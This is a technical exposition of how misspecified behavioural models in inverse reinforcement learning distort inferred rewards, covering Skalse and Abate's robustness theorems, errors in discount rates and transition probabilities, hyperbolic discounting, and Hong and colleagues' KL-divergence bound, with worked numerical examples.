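Few people who build a behavioural model know which transformation of rewards separates it from the truth, but they are more likely to know that it predicts behaviour to within about a percentage point. Skalse and Abate call g a *δ-perturbation* of f if the two models differ but their policies are at most δ apart for every reward. Of the several ways to measure the gap between policies, the examples here use the largest difference in the probability of any action.

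A model is ε-robust to δ-perturbation if it is ε-robust to every δ-perturbation whose policies it can also produce. Skalse and Abate prove that a model has this property exactly when it is *ε/δ-separating*, meaning that any two rewards more than ε apart lead to policies more than δ apart.

Suppose first that f is separating, and that the demonstrator's model g is a δ-perturbation of it. The learner returns a reward R_H with f(R_H) = g(R∗). Since g(R∗) is within δ of f(R∗), so is f(R_H). Because f is separating, it maps rewards more than ε apart to policies more than δ apart, so R_H is within ε of R∗.

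Now suppose that f is not separating. Then there are two rewards, R₁ and R₂, that are more than ε apart but lead to policies within δ of each other. Let g be the same as f except that it swaps these two policies, so that g(R₁) = f(R₂) and g(R₂) = f(R₁). This g is a δ-perturbation of f, but when the demonstrator's reward is R₁, the learner can infer R₂. (If the two policies are identical, swapping them changes nothing, but then f fails condition 2 whatever the demonstrator does.)

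A separating model never maps very different rewards to similar policies. This is easy to confuse with continuity, which means that the model maps similar rewards to similar policies. Most models that people use are continuous, and this prevents them from being separating.

### A preference of 0.02

Suppose the worker chooses between soup and salad, with β = 1. If soup is worth 0.02 more to her, she takes it with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.02), or about 0.505. If salad is worth 0.02 more, she takes soup with probability 0.495. The two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders, so their STARC distance is 1, but the probability of taking soup differs by only 0.01. If she slightly prefers soup but takes it one percentage point less often than the model predicts, her behaviour will match the model's prediction for someone who slightly prefers salad.

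The policies for reward differences of x and −x differ by about x/2, so for any δ above 0, a small enough x brings them within δ of each other. The Boltzmann-rational model is therefore not ε/δ-separating for any ε below 1 and any δ above 0.

Skalse and Abate prove the same for every continuous behavioural model in every environment. For any non-trivial reward R and any positive number c, however small, the rewards cR and −cR have opposite policy orders and are at STARC distance 1. As c shrinks, both rewards approach the zero reward, so by continuity their policies approach the policy for the zero reward, and therefore each other. The same result holds for any distance that is both sound and complete, with 1 replaced by the smallest distance between two opposite rewards.

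The proof does not depend on psychological assumptions, so it applies to any continuous model of human choice, however realistic. Skalse and Abate show that if a continuous model depends only on the proportions between rewards, so that weak preferences are as visible in behaviour as strong ones, it must predict the same policy for every reward. Shrinking a reward towards zero would leave its policy unchanged, while continuity would force that policy towards the one for zero reward. The optimality model is discontinuous at indifference, since an optimal worker with any preference for soup takes it every day. But it cannot explain a worker who takes soup on 50.5% of days, and with three or more options it has the ambiguity described above.

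Skalse and Abate say the example is not too concerning on its own, because it needs a reward very close to zero. If the worker barely cares which soup she eats, giving her the wrong one loses her at most 0.02 of reward a day. The STARC distance is 1 only because it measures errors relative to the total reward at stake, which is tiny here. A weak preference also matters little among strong ones. If the reward also covers main courses, and the worker has strong preferences about those, getting the soup wrong barely changes the distance.

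However, a near-even split can also come from a strong preference that someone's choices barely reflect, because behaviour depends on the reward only through β times the reward. Suppose an employee is choosing between two pension plans that she does not understand. One is worth 2 more to her than the other, but her β for this decision is 0.01, so she picks the better plan with probability 0.505, as if she were nearly indifferent. A one-percentage-point departure from the model reverses the inferred preference here too, but the loss is a hundred times as large.

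### Leaving out the small rewards

Excluding rewards near zero does not solve the problem. Skalse and Abate prove that it remains even if every reward must have at least a certain length, or if all rewards must have the same length, because a reward can meet either requirement with a large trivial part and still express only a tiny preference.

Suppose the worker enjoys any lunch, so that soup is worth 10.01 and salad 9.99. This reward has length 14.14, and so does (9.99, 10.01), which reverses her preference. Adding 10 to both options doesn't affect her choice, so the probabilities are still 0.505 and 0.495. In general, one can add a trivial reward at right angles to a tiny reward cR that has no trivial part. By Pythagoras, adding the same trivial reward to −cR gives a sum of the same length. The two sums can have any length, yet they remain as close together as cR and −cR and rank policies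 in opposite orders.

Another rule could set a minimum length for the canonicalised reward, which no longer contains the trivial part. Canonicalising (10.01, 9.99) gives (0.01, −0.01), so this rule excludes the soup lover, and the proof by Skalse and Abate no longer applies. The rule is enough when there are only two options. If each person's rewards for the two options differ by at least 1, they choose the one they prefer at least 73.1% of the time, and their behaviour would have to shift by at least 46 percentage points to look like that of someone with the opposite preference.

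With three options it is not enough, because strong preferences can also make different rewards produce similar behaviour. Suppose the rewards for canteen, café and sandwich are (s, 0, −s), where s measures how much the worker cares. Swapping the café and sandwich rewards gives a reward at distance 0.5 from the original, and reversing the whole order gives one at distance 1. For each change, the table gives the largest difference in the probability of choosing any one lunch, again with β = 1.

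| s | Canteen, share of days | Gap in policy when café and sandwich swap | Gap in policy when the order reverses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 33.7% | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 36.7% | 0.032 | 0.067 |
| 1 | 66.5% | 0.155 | 0.575 |
| 3 | 95.0% | 0.045 | 0.948 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 1.000 |

At the top of the table, the worker hardly cares where she eats, and a small perturbation can hide her whole order of preference. At the bottom, her behaviour clearly shows that she likes the canteen best, but she goes to the café only about once in 22,000 lunches, which is more than most people eat in a working life. Whether she prefers the café to the sandwich therefore has almost no effect on her behaviour. As s grows, the Boltzmann-rational model approaches the optimality model and becomes ambiguous in the same way.

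A guarantee therefore needs both a minimum and a maximum length for the canonicalised reward. With both limits in place, the two noisy models are separating: for every ε above 0, there is some δ above 0 such that canonicalised rewards at least ε apart produce policies more than δ apart. The pairs of canonicalised rewards that respect the limits and are at least ε apart form a closed and bounded set. The gap between their policies varies continuously over this set and is never zero, so it has a smallest value above 0, and δ can be any positive number below that value. This argument doesn't show that δ is large enough to be useful, and the table suggests that it may be very small if the limits are wide.

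The maximum is also harder to justify than the minimum. A competent driver almost never leaves the road, so her driving provides almost no information about whether she would rather hit a hedge or a wall. Assuming a limit on how strongly she can feel about these outcomes would restore the guarantee mathematically, but the assumption would be false. Skalse and Abate point out that any such restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it and the learner returns only rewards that satisfy it.

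### Worst cases and likely cases

Robustness to perturbation has to hold for every reward a person might have and every small way her behaviour might depart from the model, so one bad pair of rewards is enough to violate it. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that covers everyone, but it doesn't show that large errors are common.

For many people, a tiny change in behaviour does not produce a very different inferred reward. When the worker with the reward (3, 2, 1) departs from the Boltzmann-rational model by at most 0.01 on any lunch, the inferred reward is at most about 0.03 from the true one. The same departure produced an error of 1 for the soup lover. A policy close to an even split, or close to certainty, is a sign that the inferred reward is sensitive to small departures, so it is possible to some extent to tell the two cases apart.

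Skalse and Abate note that this is the only one of their main negative results about misspecification that depends on special rewards in this way, so assumptions about the true reward could weaken it. Giving only the learner a preference for certain kinds of reward does not weaken it, because under the noisy models the learner would only be choosing among rewards that rank policies in the same order.

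They also describe how to use a prior, a probability distribution over the rewards people are likely to have. A designer could choose a set of rewards that contains the true one with, say, 95% probability, and have the learner return a reward from this set whenever one fits. If f is ε-robust to g on the set, the error is at most ε with probability at least 95%. The set might contain only simple rewards, or only rewards that depend on a few features of the situation.

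In the soup and salad example, a shift of 0.01 can reverse the inferred preference only if the worker takes her favourite less than 51% of the time, which with β = 1 means a preference weaker than 0.04. Suppose we use a prior in which the strength of preference for soup is normally distributed across workers, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then about 3% of workers have a preference that weak. The theorem gives no guarantee, but under this prior a shift of 0.01 cannot reverse the inferred preference for the other 97%. The 3% are nearly indifferent between soup and salad, so they lose little if the inference is wrong.

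The result is only as good as the prior, though, and the prior has to describe the strength of preference relative to noise. If the same workers choose in a hurry, with β = 0.1, a shift of 0.01 can reverse any preference weaker than 0.4, and 31% of them have a preference that weak. Relying on a prior therefore requires knowing roughly how noisy people are in the decision at hand, and that noise level is part of the behavioural model that is in doubt.

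The other worst case, which assumes the most misleading departure from the model, is probably too pessimistic. Nobody picks a person's biases to mislead a learner, and a bias towards salad misleads the learner only about people who prefer soup. But biases are not random noise. If the salad is nearer the till, everyone leans towards it, so averaging over many workers does not remove the error.

### Finite data

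Perturbations arise even if the behavioural model is exactly right. Skalse and Abate point out that a learner usually has to estimate the demonstrator's policy from a limited number of observations, so the estimate will differ somewhat from the true policy.

The soup lover takes soup with probability 0.505, so over a year of 250 lunches there is a 41% chance that she will have salad more often. To reduce that chance to 5%, the learner needs about 27,000 lunches, which would take more than a century. If her preference were 1 instead of 0.02, twenty lunches would bring the chance below 1%. The number of lunches required is proportional to the inverse square of the strength of preference, so no fixed amount of data is enough for every reward.

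Small samples can also break condition 3. The worker with the reward (3, 2, 1) has a sandwich on 9% of days, so the chance that she has none in ten lunches is 39%. If she has none, the observed frequency is zero, which the Boltzmann-rational model cannot produce with any finite reward. The learner then has to accept an approximate fit or use a prior to keep the inferred reward finite.

More data reduces sampling error, but it doesn't correct the error from a misspecified model. Suppose the soup lover accidentally takes the nearer salad just often enough that she has soup on 49.5% of days. After 27,000 lunches, a learner that assumes she is Boltzmann-rational has a 95% chance of having seen more salad than soup, and so of inferring that she prefers salad. Further observation will only make it more certain of this.

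## What if the demonstrator discounts or pictures the environment slightly differently?

A learner can assume the right kind of behavioural model and still give it the wrong values. The Boltzmann-rational model needs a rationality parameter β, a discount rate γ and a set of transition probabilities, and the learner usually has to guess all of them for a human demonstrator. A wrong β does no harm, because it only rescales the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate prove that errors in the discount rate or the transition probabilities, however small, are much more dangerous.

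A behavioural model is *invariant* to potential shaping if shaping a reward never changes the policy that the model predicts, and invariant to S'-redistribution if redistribution never does. Suppose the learner assumes the wrong discount rate for the demonstrator. If the model is invariant to potential shaping at whatever rate it assumes, it is not ε-robust to this error for any ε below 0.5. This holds in every environment where some choice of action affects what happens next. If the learner instead has the wrong transition probabilities, a model that is invariant to S'-redistribution is also not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, even if the probabilities are wrong for only one action in one state. Both theorems hold whichever discount rate and transition probabilities we use to calculate the STARC distance.

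All three standard models are invariant in both ways, as is nearly any model that uses exponential discounting and depends only on expected reward. A model of a risk-averse person would be an exception, because such a person reacts when an action's possible outcomes become more spread out, even if their average stays the same. Skalse and Abate note that people are often sensitive to risk. However, a model that the theorem doesn't cover isn't necessarily robust.

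Neither a wrong discount rate nor wrong transition probabilities would show up in the data, because the Boltzmann-rational model can reproduce any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability by choosing a suitable reward, whatever discount rate and transition probabilities it assumes.

### Where the 0.5 comes from

Let R† be a reward that is trivial at the demonstrator's discount rate but not at some other rate. At her own rate, neither R† nor −R† favours any policy over another, so she behaves the same way under both. The learner therefore infers the same reward, R_H, in both cases. At the other rate, R† and −R† rank policies in opposite orders, so they are at distance 1. By the triangle inequality, the distances from R_H to R† and to −R† sum to at least 1, so at least one of these distances is 0.5 or more.

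This argument measures distance at a discount rate other than the demonstrator's. If we measure it at her rate instead, the learner's rate is the one that differs, and the ambiguity is in the learner's model. The learner can take any reward that fits her behaviour, add or subtract a large multiple of some R† that is trivial at the learner's rate, and get a reward that fits equally well. At her rate, these rewards are up to 1 apart.

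A guarantee of 0.5 would be of little use, because a learner could achieve it by ignoring the data and returning a trivial reward, which is exactly 0.5 from every non-trivial one. Returning a non-trivial reward instead makes the worst case worse, because if R_H is at an angle θ to R†, its distances from R† and −R† are sin(θ/2) and cos(θ/2), and the larger of these is at least about 0.71.

### A direct route and a detour

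Skalse and Abate explain the discount theorem with a three-state environment. Suppose a driver can go straight home or stop at a friend's house on the way. She discounts at 0.95 per step, but the learner assumes 0.90. The direct route is worth 1 to her and each step of the detour is worth 0, so with β = 1 she takes the direct route on 73% of trips.

If the reward for the first step of the detour is raised by 95 and the reward for the second is cut by 100, the detour is still worth 95 − 0.95 × 100 = 0 at her discount rate, and she still takes the direct route on 73% of trips. At the learner's rate of 0.90, however, the detour is now worth 95 − 0.90 × 100 = 5, which is 4 more than the direct route. The learner sees the same 73% under both rewards and infers that the direct route is better by 1. At the learner's discount rate, that is correct for the original reward but ranks the two routes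 the wrong way round for the altered one.

The added rewards work like a loan. If each step is a year, someone who discounts at 0.95 does not care whether she borrows 95 today and repays 100 next year, but someone who discounts at 0.90 gains 5 by doing so. If the rates are 0.95 and 0.949, the loan must be fifty times as large to produce the same gain, with 4,750 borrowed now and 5,000 repaid next year. In general, a repayment of x on the second step changes the detour's value by x times the difference between the two rates, so if rewards can be arbitrarily large, no difference in the discount rate is small enough to be safe.

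The same thing happens in larger environments, because potential shaping cancels out at only one discount rate. At any other rate, part of the shaping remains, and if the shaping is large enough, this remainder outweighs the rest of the reward.

The gap between two discount rates also depends on the length of a time step. Rates of 0.95 and 0.90 per year are about 0.99986 and 0.99971 per day. In a model with daily steps, an error of only 0.00015 can therefore distort the value of a reward a year away as much as an error of 0.05 does in a model with yearly steps.

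The error does no damage if a system plans in the same environment and keeps the learner's rate of 0.90, because it will then choose the direct route, which the driver also prefers. The learner fitted its reward to her behaviour at that rate, so the errors in the reward and the discount rate cancel. Correcting only the discount rate can make the system choose the wrong route. For example, the learner could equally well have inferred −90 for the first step of the detour and +100 for the second. Together these are worth 0 at a rate of 0.90 but 5 at the correct rate of 0.95, so the system would now send her on the detour.

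### Odds of 51 to 49

The demonstrator acts on the transition probabilities she believes are true. A learner can therefore get these probabilities wrong by misjudging the environment or by wrongly assuming that the demonstrator judges it correctly.

Suppose the demonstrator can choose between a certain reward of 1 and a gamble that gives her +100 or −100. If she thinks the odds are even, the gamble is worth 0, and with β = 1 she takes the certain reward 73% of the time. She would do the same if both outcomes of the gamble were worth 0 to her. But if the learner puts the odds at 51 to 49 in favour of +100, the gamble is worth 0.51 × 100 − 0.49 × 100 = 2 under the first reward function, which is more than the certain reward, and still 0 under the second. The two reward functions favour different choices at those odds and are at distance 1, even though they produce identical behaviour in the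 demonstrator.

More generally, a gamble that pays c(1 − p) with probability p and −cp otherwise averages zero. If the first outcome has some other probability q, the average is c(q − p), which can be made any number by choosing c. With payoffs of ±1,000, an error of a tenth of a percentage point in the probability is enough to make the gamble worth 2.

Skalse and Abate also give an example with an agent on a grid that wraps around at the edges. The agent can choose to go up, down, left or right. In one version the floor is slippery, so an agent that chooses right moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability 1/3. The other directions work in the same way. In the second version, the agent always moves in the direction it chooses. The following two rewards have the properties they describe:

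| Move | Reward A | Reward B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |

On the slippery floor, choosing right earns an average of 1 under both rewards, because (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Choosing left earns −1, and choosing up or down earns 0. The two rewards therefore produce the same behaviour. Without slipping, A rewards the agent for going right and B for going left, so they rank all policies in opposite orders.

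A much smaller change to the floor has the same effect if the rewards are larger. Suppose B gives −199 for moving straight right and 101 for moving diagonally right, again with the signs reversed for left. On the original slippery floor, choosing right still earns 1 on average. If the agent instead goes straight 34% of the time and along each diagonal 33%, choosing right earns −1 on average.

### Using the reward in a new environment

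These examples also show why a reward inferred in one environment can fail in another, even if the behavioural model is exact. Skalse and Abate prove that, whatever the demonstrator does, her behaviour fits rewards that are up to 1 apart once the transition probabilities change. The same is true if the system that uses the reward has a different discount rate from hers. The rewards that fit her behaviour may have different optimal policies.

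The office worker from the earlier sections discounts at 0.5. The canteen is worth 3 to her, and the café, which is open with probability 0.8, is worth 2. A colleague has the same tastes in food but also cares strongly whether the café is open. He gains an extra 4 when he finds it open and loses 16 when he finds it shut. The expected effect is zero, since 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0, so he goes to the café exactly as often as she does.

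Now the café extends its hours and is open with probability 0.9. It is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25 to her, so the canteen is still better. It is worth 2.25 + 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 16 = 4.25 to him, so he should switch. A learner could not have worked out from their earlier behaviour which of them would benefit from the change, because that behaviour depended only on the average of the two outcomes.

Watching the colleague under both sets of opening hours would help. The 0.1 change in probability adds 2 to the value he places on the café, so the values of finding it open and finding it shut must differ by 20. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 result by Haoyang Cao and colleagues that combining observations from several environments makes the reward less ambiguous. But if the environments are nearly the same, the estimate is very sensitive to noise. If the probability changed by only 0.01, an error of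 0.1 in the estimated value would become an error of 10 in the difference between the outcomes.

### Which restrictions help

Most of the examples so far rely on large rewards that cancel under one discount rate or model of the environment but not under another. A learner could try to rule these examples out by restricting the rewards it considers. Skalse and Abate show that this can remove the grounds for both theorems, but the restrictions that work best are the least realistic.

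One option is to let rewards depend only on the state and the action, and not on the outcome, as many algorithms already do. No two rewards of this kind differ by S'-redistribution alone, so the theorem about transition probabilities no longer applies. However, this doesn't solve the problem with the café. Suppose the colleague gets an extra 8 for whatever he does inside the open café and loses 32 for whatever he does outside the shut one. These rewards depend only on state and action, and they arrive one step later, so discounting halves them to 4 and −16. They have exactly the same effect as before. Skalse and Abate note that potential shaping and redistribution can still combine to give changes of the form

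R₂(s, a) = R₁(s, a) + γ · E[ Φ(S′) ] − Φ(s)

The average in the middle term depends on the transition probabilities, so a change that is harmless under one set can matter under another.

Another option is to allow only one rewarded transition. If the driver only wants to reach her friend's house, no other reward can cancel that one out. A wrong discount rate then changes how much she seems to want to get there, but not whether she seems to want to. This may be a reasonable assumption for a game that ends in a win, but it excludes anyone who values more than one outcome.

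With two rewards, a moderate error in the discount rate can be serious even if nothing cancels. Suppose a person chooses between a reward of 2 now and a reward of 13 after fifty steps. At her discount rate of 0.95, the later reward is worth 1 now, so with β = 1 she takes the immediate one 73% of the time. A learner that knows the immediate reward is 2 but assumes a discount rate of 0.90 must infer a later reward of 194 to explain why she sometimes waits. At 0.95, that reward would be worth 14.9 now, so a system that used it to plan at her true rate would always make her wait. If the learner assumes 0.949 instead, it infers a later reward of 13.7, worth 1.05 now at her true rate, and correctly concludes that she prefers the immediate one. A small error in the discount rate has little effect with rewards of this size, but the effect grows with the delay.

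A limit on the size of rewards makes this more general. If no reward in the driver's problem can exceed 100 in either direction, an error of δ in the discount rate changes the value of her detour by at most 100δ. Her preference of 1 for the direct route therefore survives any error below 0.01. Similarly, if the payoffs of the gamble lie between −100 and 100, an error of less than half a percentage point in the odds cannot reverse a preference of 1. In a process that never ends, with rewards of at most M, the discounted total can change by at most

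M · |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

The error is 0.39M for discount rates of 0.95 and 0.949, and 10M for 0.95 and 0.90. It is proportional to the difference between the rates, but the multiplier is almost 400 in the first case. Joey Hong and colleagues also prove bounds for errors in the discount rate and the transition probabilities, under an additional condition.

Such a limit is useful only if the largest rewards are not too large compared with the preferences the learner is trying to infer, which is false of many important decisions. A mortgage, a degree or an operation has large drawbacks and large benefits at different times, and the two may be nearly equal in size. Rare disasters cause the same problem when the assumed transition probabilities are slightly wrong. If a crash is as bad for a driver as a million minutes of delay, an error of one in a million in the assumed risk of a crash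 matters as much to her choice of route as an extra minute of driving. A limit low enough to give a useful guarantee would exclude her true reward.

Restricting the possible rewards may remove the grounds for a theorem, but that does not make the model robust. The Boltzmann-rational model recovers the exact policy order with the wrong transition probabilities only if the error affects behaviour exactly as a change in β would, for every reward that the restriction allows. Skalse and Abate conclude that restrictions leave the overall picture mostly unchanged. Luca Viano and colleagues instead designed an algorithm to reduce the effect of wrong transition probabilities.

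### People who discount in other ways

The right discount rate for human demonstrators is hard to find. Skalse and Abate cite a 2009 meta-analysis by Marco Percoco and Peter Nijkamp as evidence that estimates of how fast people discount future rewards vary fairly widely. People may not even have a single rate. A constant rate implies *exponential* discounting, in which a reward t steps away has weight γᵗ, but extensive work in the behavioural sciences suggests that *hyperbolic* discounting, with weight 1/(1 + kt), describes people better. With k = 1, the first step of delay halves a reward's value, while the tenth reduces the remaining value by only 9%. Estimates of such a person's discount rate would therefore depend on the delays she was offered.

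Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, ask what a learner can infer from people who discount non-exponentially. In their main example, a person can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1 or go home for 0. If she buys it, she can then either go home or exercise for −16 and enjoy the benefits one step later for 30. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 before she buys the membership, so she should carry it out. Once she has bought it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and she would rather go home. Every form of discounting except exponential can lead to such reversals.

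Her behaviour depends on how she deals with her changing preferences. A *resolute* agent sticks to the original plan, so she buys the membership and exercises. A *naïve* agent doesn't expect to change her mind, so she buys the membership but then goes home instead of exercising. A *sophisticated* agent foresees that she would not exercise, so she never buys the membership. With exponential discounting, all three would behave the same way.

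Suppose she is naïve and her choices are noisy, with β = 1. She buys the membership 73% of the time but, once she has it, exercises only 27% of the time. A learner that assumes exponential discounting, and sets the reward for going home to 0, infers from the 27% that exercising is worse than going home by 1. Going home is then the best use of a membership, and its value is 0. To explain why she usually buys one anyway, the learner must infer a reward of +1 for paying the fee, when the true reward is −1. It makes this error whatever discount rate it assumes.

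A learner that knows how the demonstrator discounts can do better. Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of a noisy naïve or sophisticated agent determines its reward up to a modified form of potential shaping, which changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount. They have no exact result for resolute agents, whose choices can depend on how much time has passed. Their analysis also requires that the process always ends within a fixed number of steps, because otherwise the hyperbolic weights can add up to infinity.

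But this is not enough information to plan for her with a different kind of discounting. Someone building a system to help her might well want it to discount exponentially, at some rate γ, so that it doesn't copy her changes of mind. Skalse and Abate show that if γ differs from the weight she gives to a reward one step away, then in nearly every environment, every possible true reward has an alternative that produces the same behaviour in her but has different optimal policies for the system. If the weights agree one step ahead and differ later, this still happens in some environments. With k = 1 and γ = 0.5, for example, both weights are 1/2 after one step, but after two steps hers is 1/3 and the system's is 1/4.

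They leave open what happens if the learner assumes the wrong form of discounting, but the driver's detour rules out a general guarantee. Suppose she discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so that the second step has a weight of 1/2, and the direct route is worth 0. The detour is also worth 0 to her whether its steps have rewards of 50 and −100 or −50 and 100, so in both cases she takes each route half of the time. For a learner that assumes exponential discounting at 0.95, the detour is worth −45 with the first pair of rewards and +45 with the second. The two rewards are at distance 1 at that rate, so any reward the learner infers from the even split is at least 0.5 from one of them.

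## When does a better model of the demonstrator guarantee a better reward?

The theorems so far assume that the learner can find a reward that explains the demonstrator's behaviour exactly, but in practice it often can't. If a reward function for a road network has 22 unknown weights and a driver passes thousands of junctions, no choice of weights will match her behaviour at every one. The learner then returns whichever reward fits best. We want to know whether improving the behavioural model brings that reward closer to the true one.

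### The closest fit

Most algorithms choose the reward by *maximum likelihood*, returning the reward under which the observed actions are most probable. Suppose the office worker prefers soup to salad by 1, so that the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1 predicts soup on 73.1% of days. But the weather also affects her, and she takes soup on 78.1% of cold days and 68.1% of warm ones. If the learner's reward function has only one unknown, the strength θ of her preference for soup, no value of θ fits both figures.

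The measure of fit that matters here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) · log( p(a) / q(a) )

where p is the demonstrator's policy, q is the one that the model predicts, and the sum runs over actions. Its unit is the nat. It is zero only if the two policies are identical, and it is about 0.0066 nats for the worker's cold days. It is also lopsided. A model that gives a very low probability to something the demonstrator often does has a large divergence, while one that gives some probability to things she never does has a much smaller one.

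Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) show in two lines why this measure appears. With unlimited data, the average log-probability that a model q gives to the observed actions is

E[ log q(a) ] = E[ log p(a) ] − D(p ‖ q)

The first term on the right does not depend on the model, so the reward that makes the data most probable also has the smallest divergence. Halbert White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (*Econometrica*, 1982) sets out the conditions for this rigorously.

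In the soup example, the best-fitting θ reproduces the overall frequency of soup. If half the observed days are cold, that frequency is 73.1% and the learner correctly infers a preference of 1. If the learner watches her in winter, when 80% of days are cold, the frequency is 76.1% and it infers 1.16. The choice of days changes the inferred preference because the model is wrong; with a correct model, it would affect only how quickly the learner reached the right answer.

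The same holds for sequences of decisions. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study the maximal causal entropy model. They show that with unlimited data, maximum likelihood and the usual algorithm for this model both return the reward whose trajectories (sequences of states and actions) are closest to the demonstrator's in KL divergence. When the reward is a weighted sum of features and the data can distinguish all the weights, the squared distance between the usual algorithm's estimate and this best-fitting reward shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n demonstrations. But the result does not show that the reward that best imitates the demonstrator is close to her true reward.

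### A demonstrator built to mislead

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask when the inferred reward is close to the true one. They describe a reward by a list of parameters θ and measure the learner's error as the squared Euclidean distance between the true parameters θ∗ and the inferred ones. They chose this measure over how well a system performs with the inferred reward because the point of learning a reward is to use it in new environments, some of which magnify even a tiny error in the reward.

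Their first result is discouraging. It covers any problem with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal, and any assumed model and dataset. However small a number ε one picks, there is a demonstrator whose policy is within ε nats of the model's in every state and for every reward, and yet the learner's squared error is more than half the largest possible. (Half should be about a quarter. If θ lies between 0 and 1 and the learner infers 0.5, the truth can't be more than 0.5 away, which is a squared error of 0.25 out of a possible 1.)

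The proof starts with the reward that the learner would infer from the dataset and a true reward θ∗ far from it. It then defines a demonstrator who behaves exactly as the model predicts for every reward except θ∗. If her reward is θ∗, she strongly favours actions within a tiny interval around each recorded action. The recorded actions are then more probable under θ∗ than under any other reward, but the learner still infers the first reward because its model doesn't include this preference. Narrowing the intervals makes the divergence between the demonstrator and the model arbitrarily small.

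In Hong and colleagues' example, a person chooses a number a between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of

r(a; θ) = a^θ · (1 − a)^(1 − θ)

so she prefers high numbers if θ is near 1 and low numbers if it is near 0. The learner sees a single choice very close to 1 and infers that θ is near 1. In fact θ is below 0.001, and for people with such a low θ, numbers in a minute interval around the observed one are a billion times as likely as the model predicts.

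The theorem requires each recorded action to be the demonstrator's most probable one. With continuous actions, this is a weak safeguard against unlucky data, because a peak in probability density can be so narrow that she almost never chooses an action there. For the divergence in the example to stay below 0.01 nats, she can choose a number in the special interval only about once in 2,000 attempts. The learner therefore makes its enormous error only after a very unusual choice, and a longer dataset of such choices would be rarer still. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and unlikely to occur in practice. Skalse and Abate's perturbation theorem is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because it doesn't depend on an unlucky sample.

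### A bound proportional to the divergence

Hong and colleagues' main result is positive, and it depends on an assumption called *strong log-concavity*. A policy satisfies it if there is a constant c above 0 such that, for every state s, every action a and any two parameter values θ and θ′,

log π(a | s; θ′) ≤ log π(a | s; θ) + ∇log π(a | s; θ) · (θ′ − θ) − (c/2) · ‖θ′ − θ‖²

Here ∇ is the slope with respect to θ. The log-probability of an action, plotted against θ, must bend downwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. A reward far from the best fit must therefore explain the behaviour noticeably worse.

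Let π∗ be the demonstrator's policy, π̃ the assumed one and θ̃ the inferred parameters. Hong and colleagues' bound is

E‖θ̃ − θ∗‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[ D( π∗(· | s; θ∗) ‖ π̃(· | s; θ∗) ) ]

The average on the right is over the states that the demonstrator visits. The model only has to be accurate in those states and for her true reward, so mistakes about how demonstrators with other rewards would behave don't affect the average.

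The proof has four steps.

1. Let L̃(θ) be the average negative log-probability of the data under the assumed model, and L∗(θ) the same under the demonstrator's own. The two differ by the average of log(π∗/π̃) over the recorded actions.
2. The inferred θ̃ minimises L̃, so log-concavity gives (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ∗‖² ≤ L̃(θ∗) − L̃(θ̃). Hong and colleagues assume that θ∗ is the unique minimum of L∗, which gives (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ∗‖² ≤ L∗(θ̃) − L∗(θ∗).
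3. When we add these inequalities, everything cancels except the average of log(π∗/π̃) at θ∗ minus the same average at θ̃.
4. Averaged over datasets, the first of these terms is the divergence in the bound. Hong and colleagues treat the second as a divergence too, which would make it at least zero, and drop it.

The last step is mistaken. The recorded actions come from a demonstrator with reward θ∗, so the average at θ̃ is not a KL divergence and can be negative. With unlimited data, however, the same bound follows from the first inequality in step 2 alone. L̃(θ∗) − L̃(θ̃) is then the model's divergence from the demonstrator's behaviour at θ∗ minus its divergence at θ̃, and the divergence at θ̃ can't be negative.

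This repair also makes the result more useful, because only the *assumed* model must be log-concave, and a designer can check that without knowing anything about the person. With limited data, there is also sampling error.

### How large is c?

Suppose there are two actions, β = 1, and θ is the difference between their rewards. The curvature of either action's log-probability is then p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the first action. It is largest, at 0.25, when the person is indifferent, and falls towards zero as her preference grows. The constant c has to hold for every reward the learner considers, so it depends on the strongest preference those rewards imply.

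| Range of reward differences | c | 2/c |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 to 1 | 0.197 | 10 |
| −2 to 2 | 0.105 | 19 |
| −5 to 5 | 0.0066 | 301 |
| No limit | 0 | no bound |

Someone who prefers soup by 5 and someone who prefers it by 6 both take it more than 99% of the time, so a small error in the model can easily lead us to mistake one for the other. A range of −5 to 5 is reasonable, but it makes the bound about sixteen times as loose as a range of −2 to 2 does.

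When the days are split equally between cold and warm, the plain Boltzmann-rational model diverges from the worker's behaviour by an average of 0.0064 nats. With rewards between −2 and 2, the bound limits the squared error to 19 × 0.0064 = 0.12, so the error is at most 0.35. The actual error is zero because the effects of cold and warm weather happen to cancel.

Now suppose a researcher learns how cold weather affects the worker and models it exactly, but knows nothing about the effect of warm weather. The average divergence falls by half, to 0.0031 nats. For someone who prefers soup by 2, the new model predicts soup on 91% of cold days instead of 88%, which lowers c to 0.085 and raises 2/c to 23.5. The bound on the squared error is now 23.5 × 0.0031 = 0.073, so the error is at most 0.27. Yet the learner now infers a preference of 0.87 instead of 1, because it correctly attributes the extra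 soup on cold days to the weather but still treats the missing soup on warm days as evidence about the worker's tastes.

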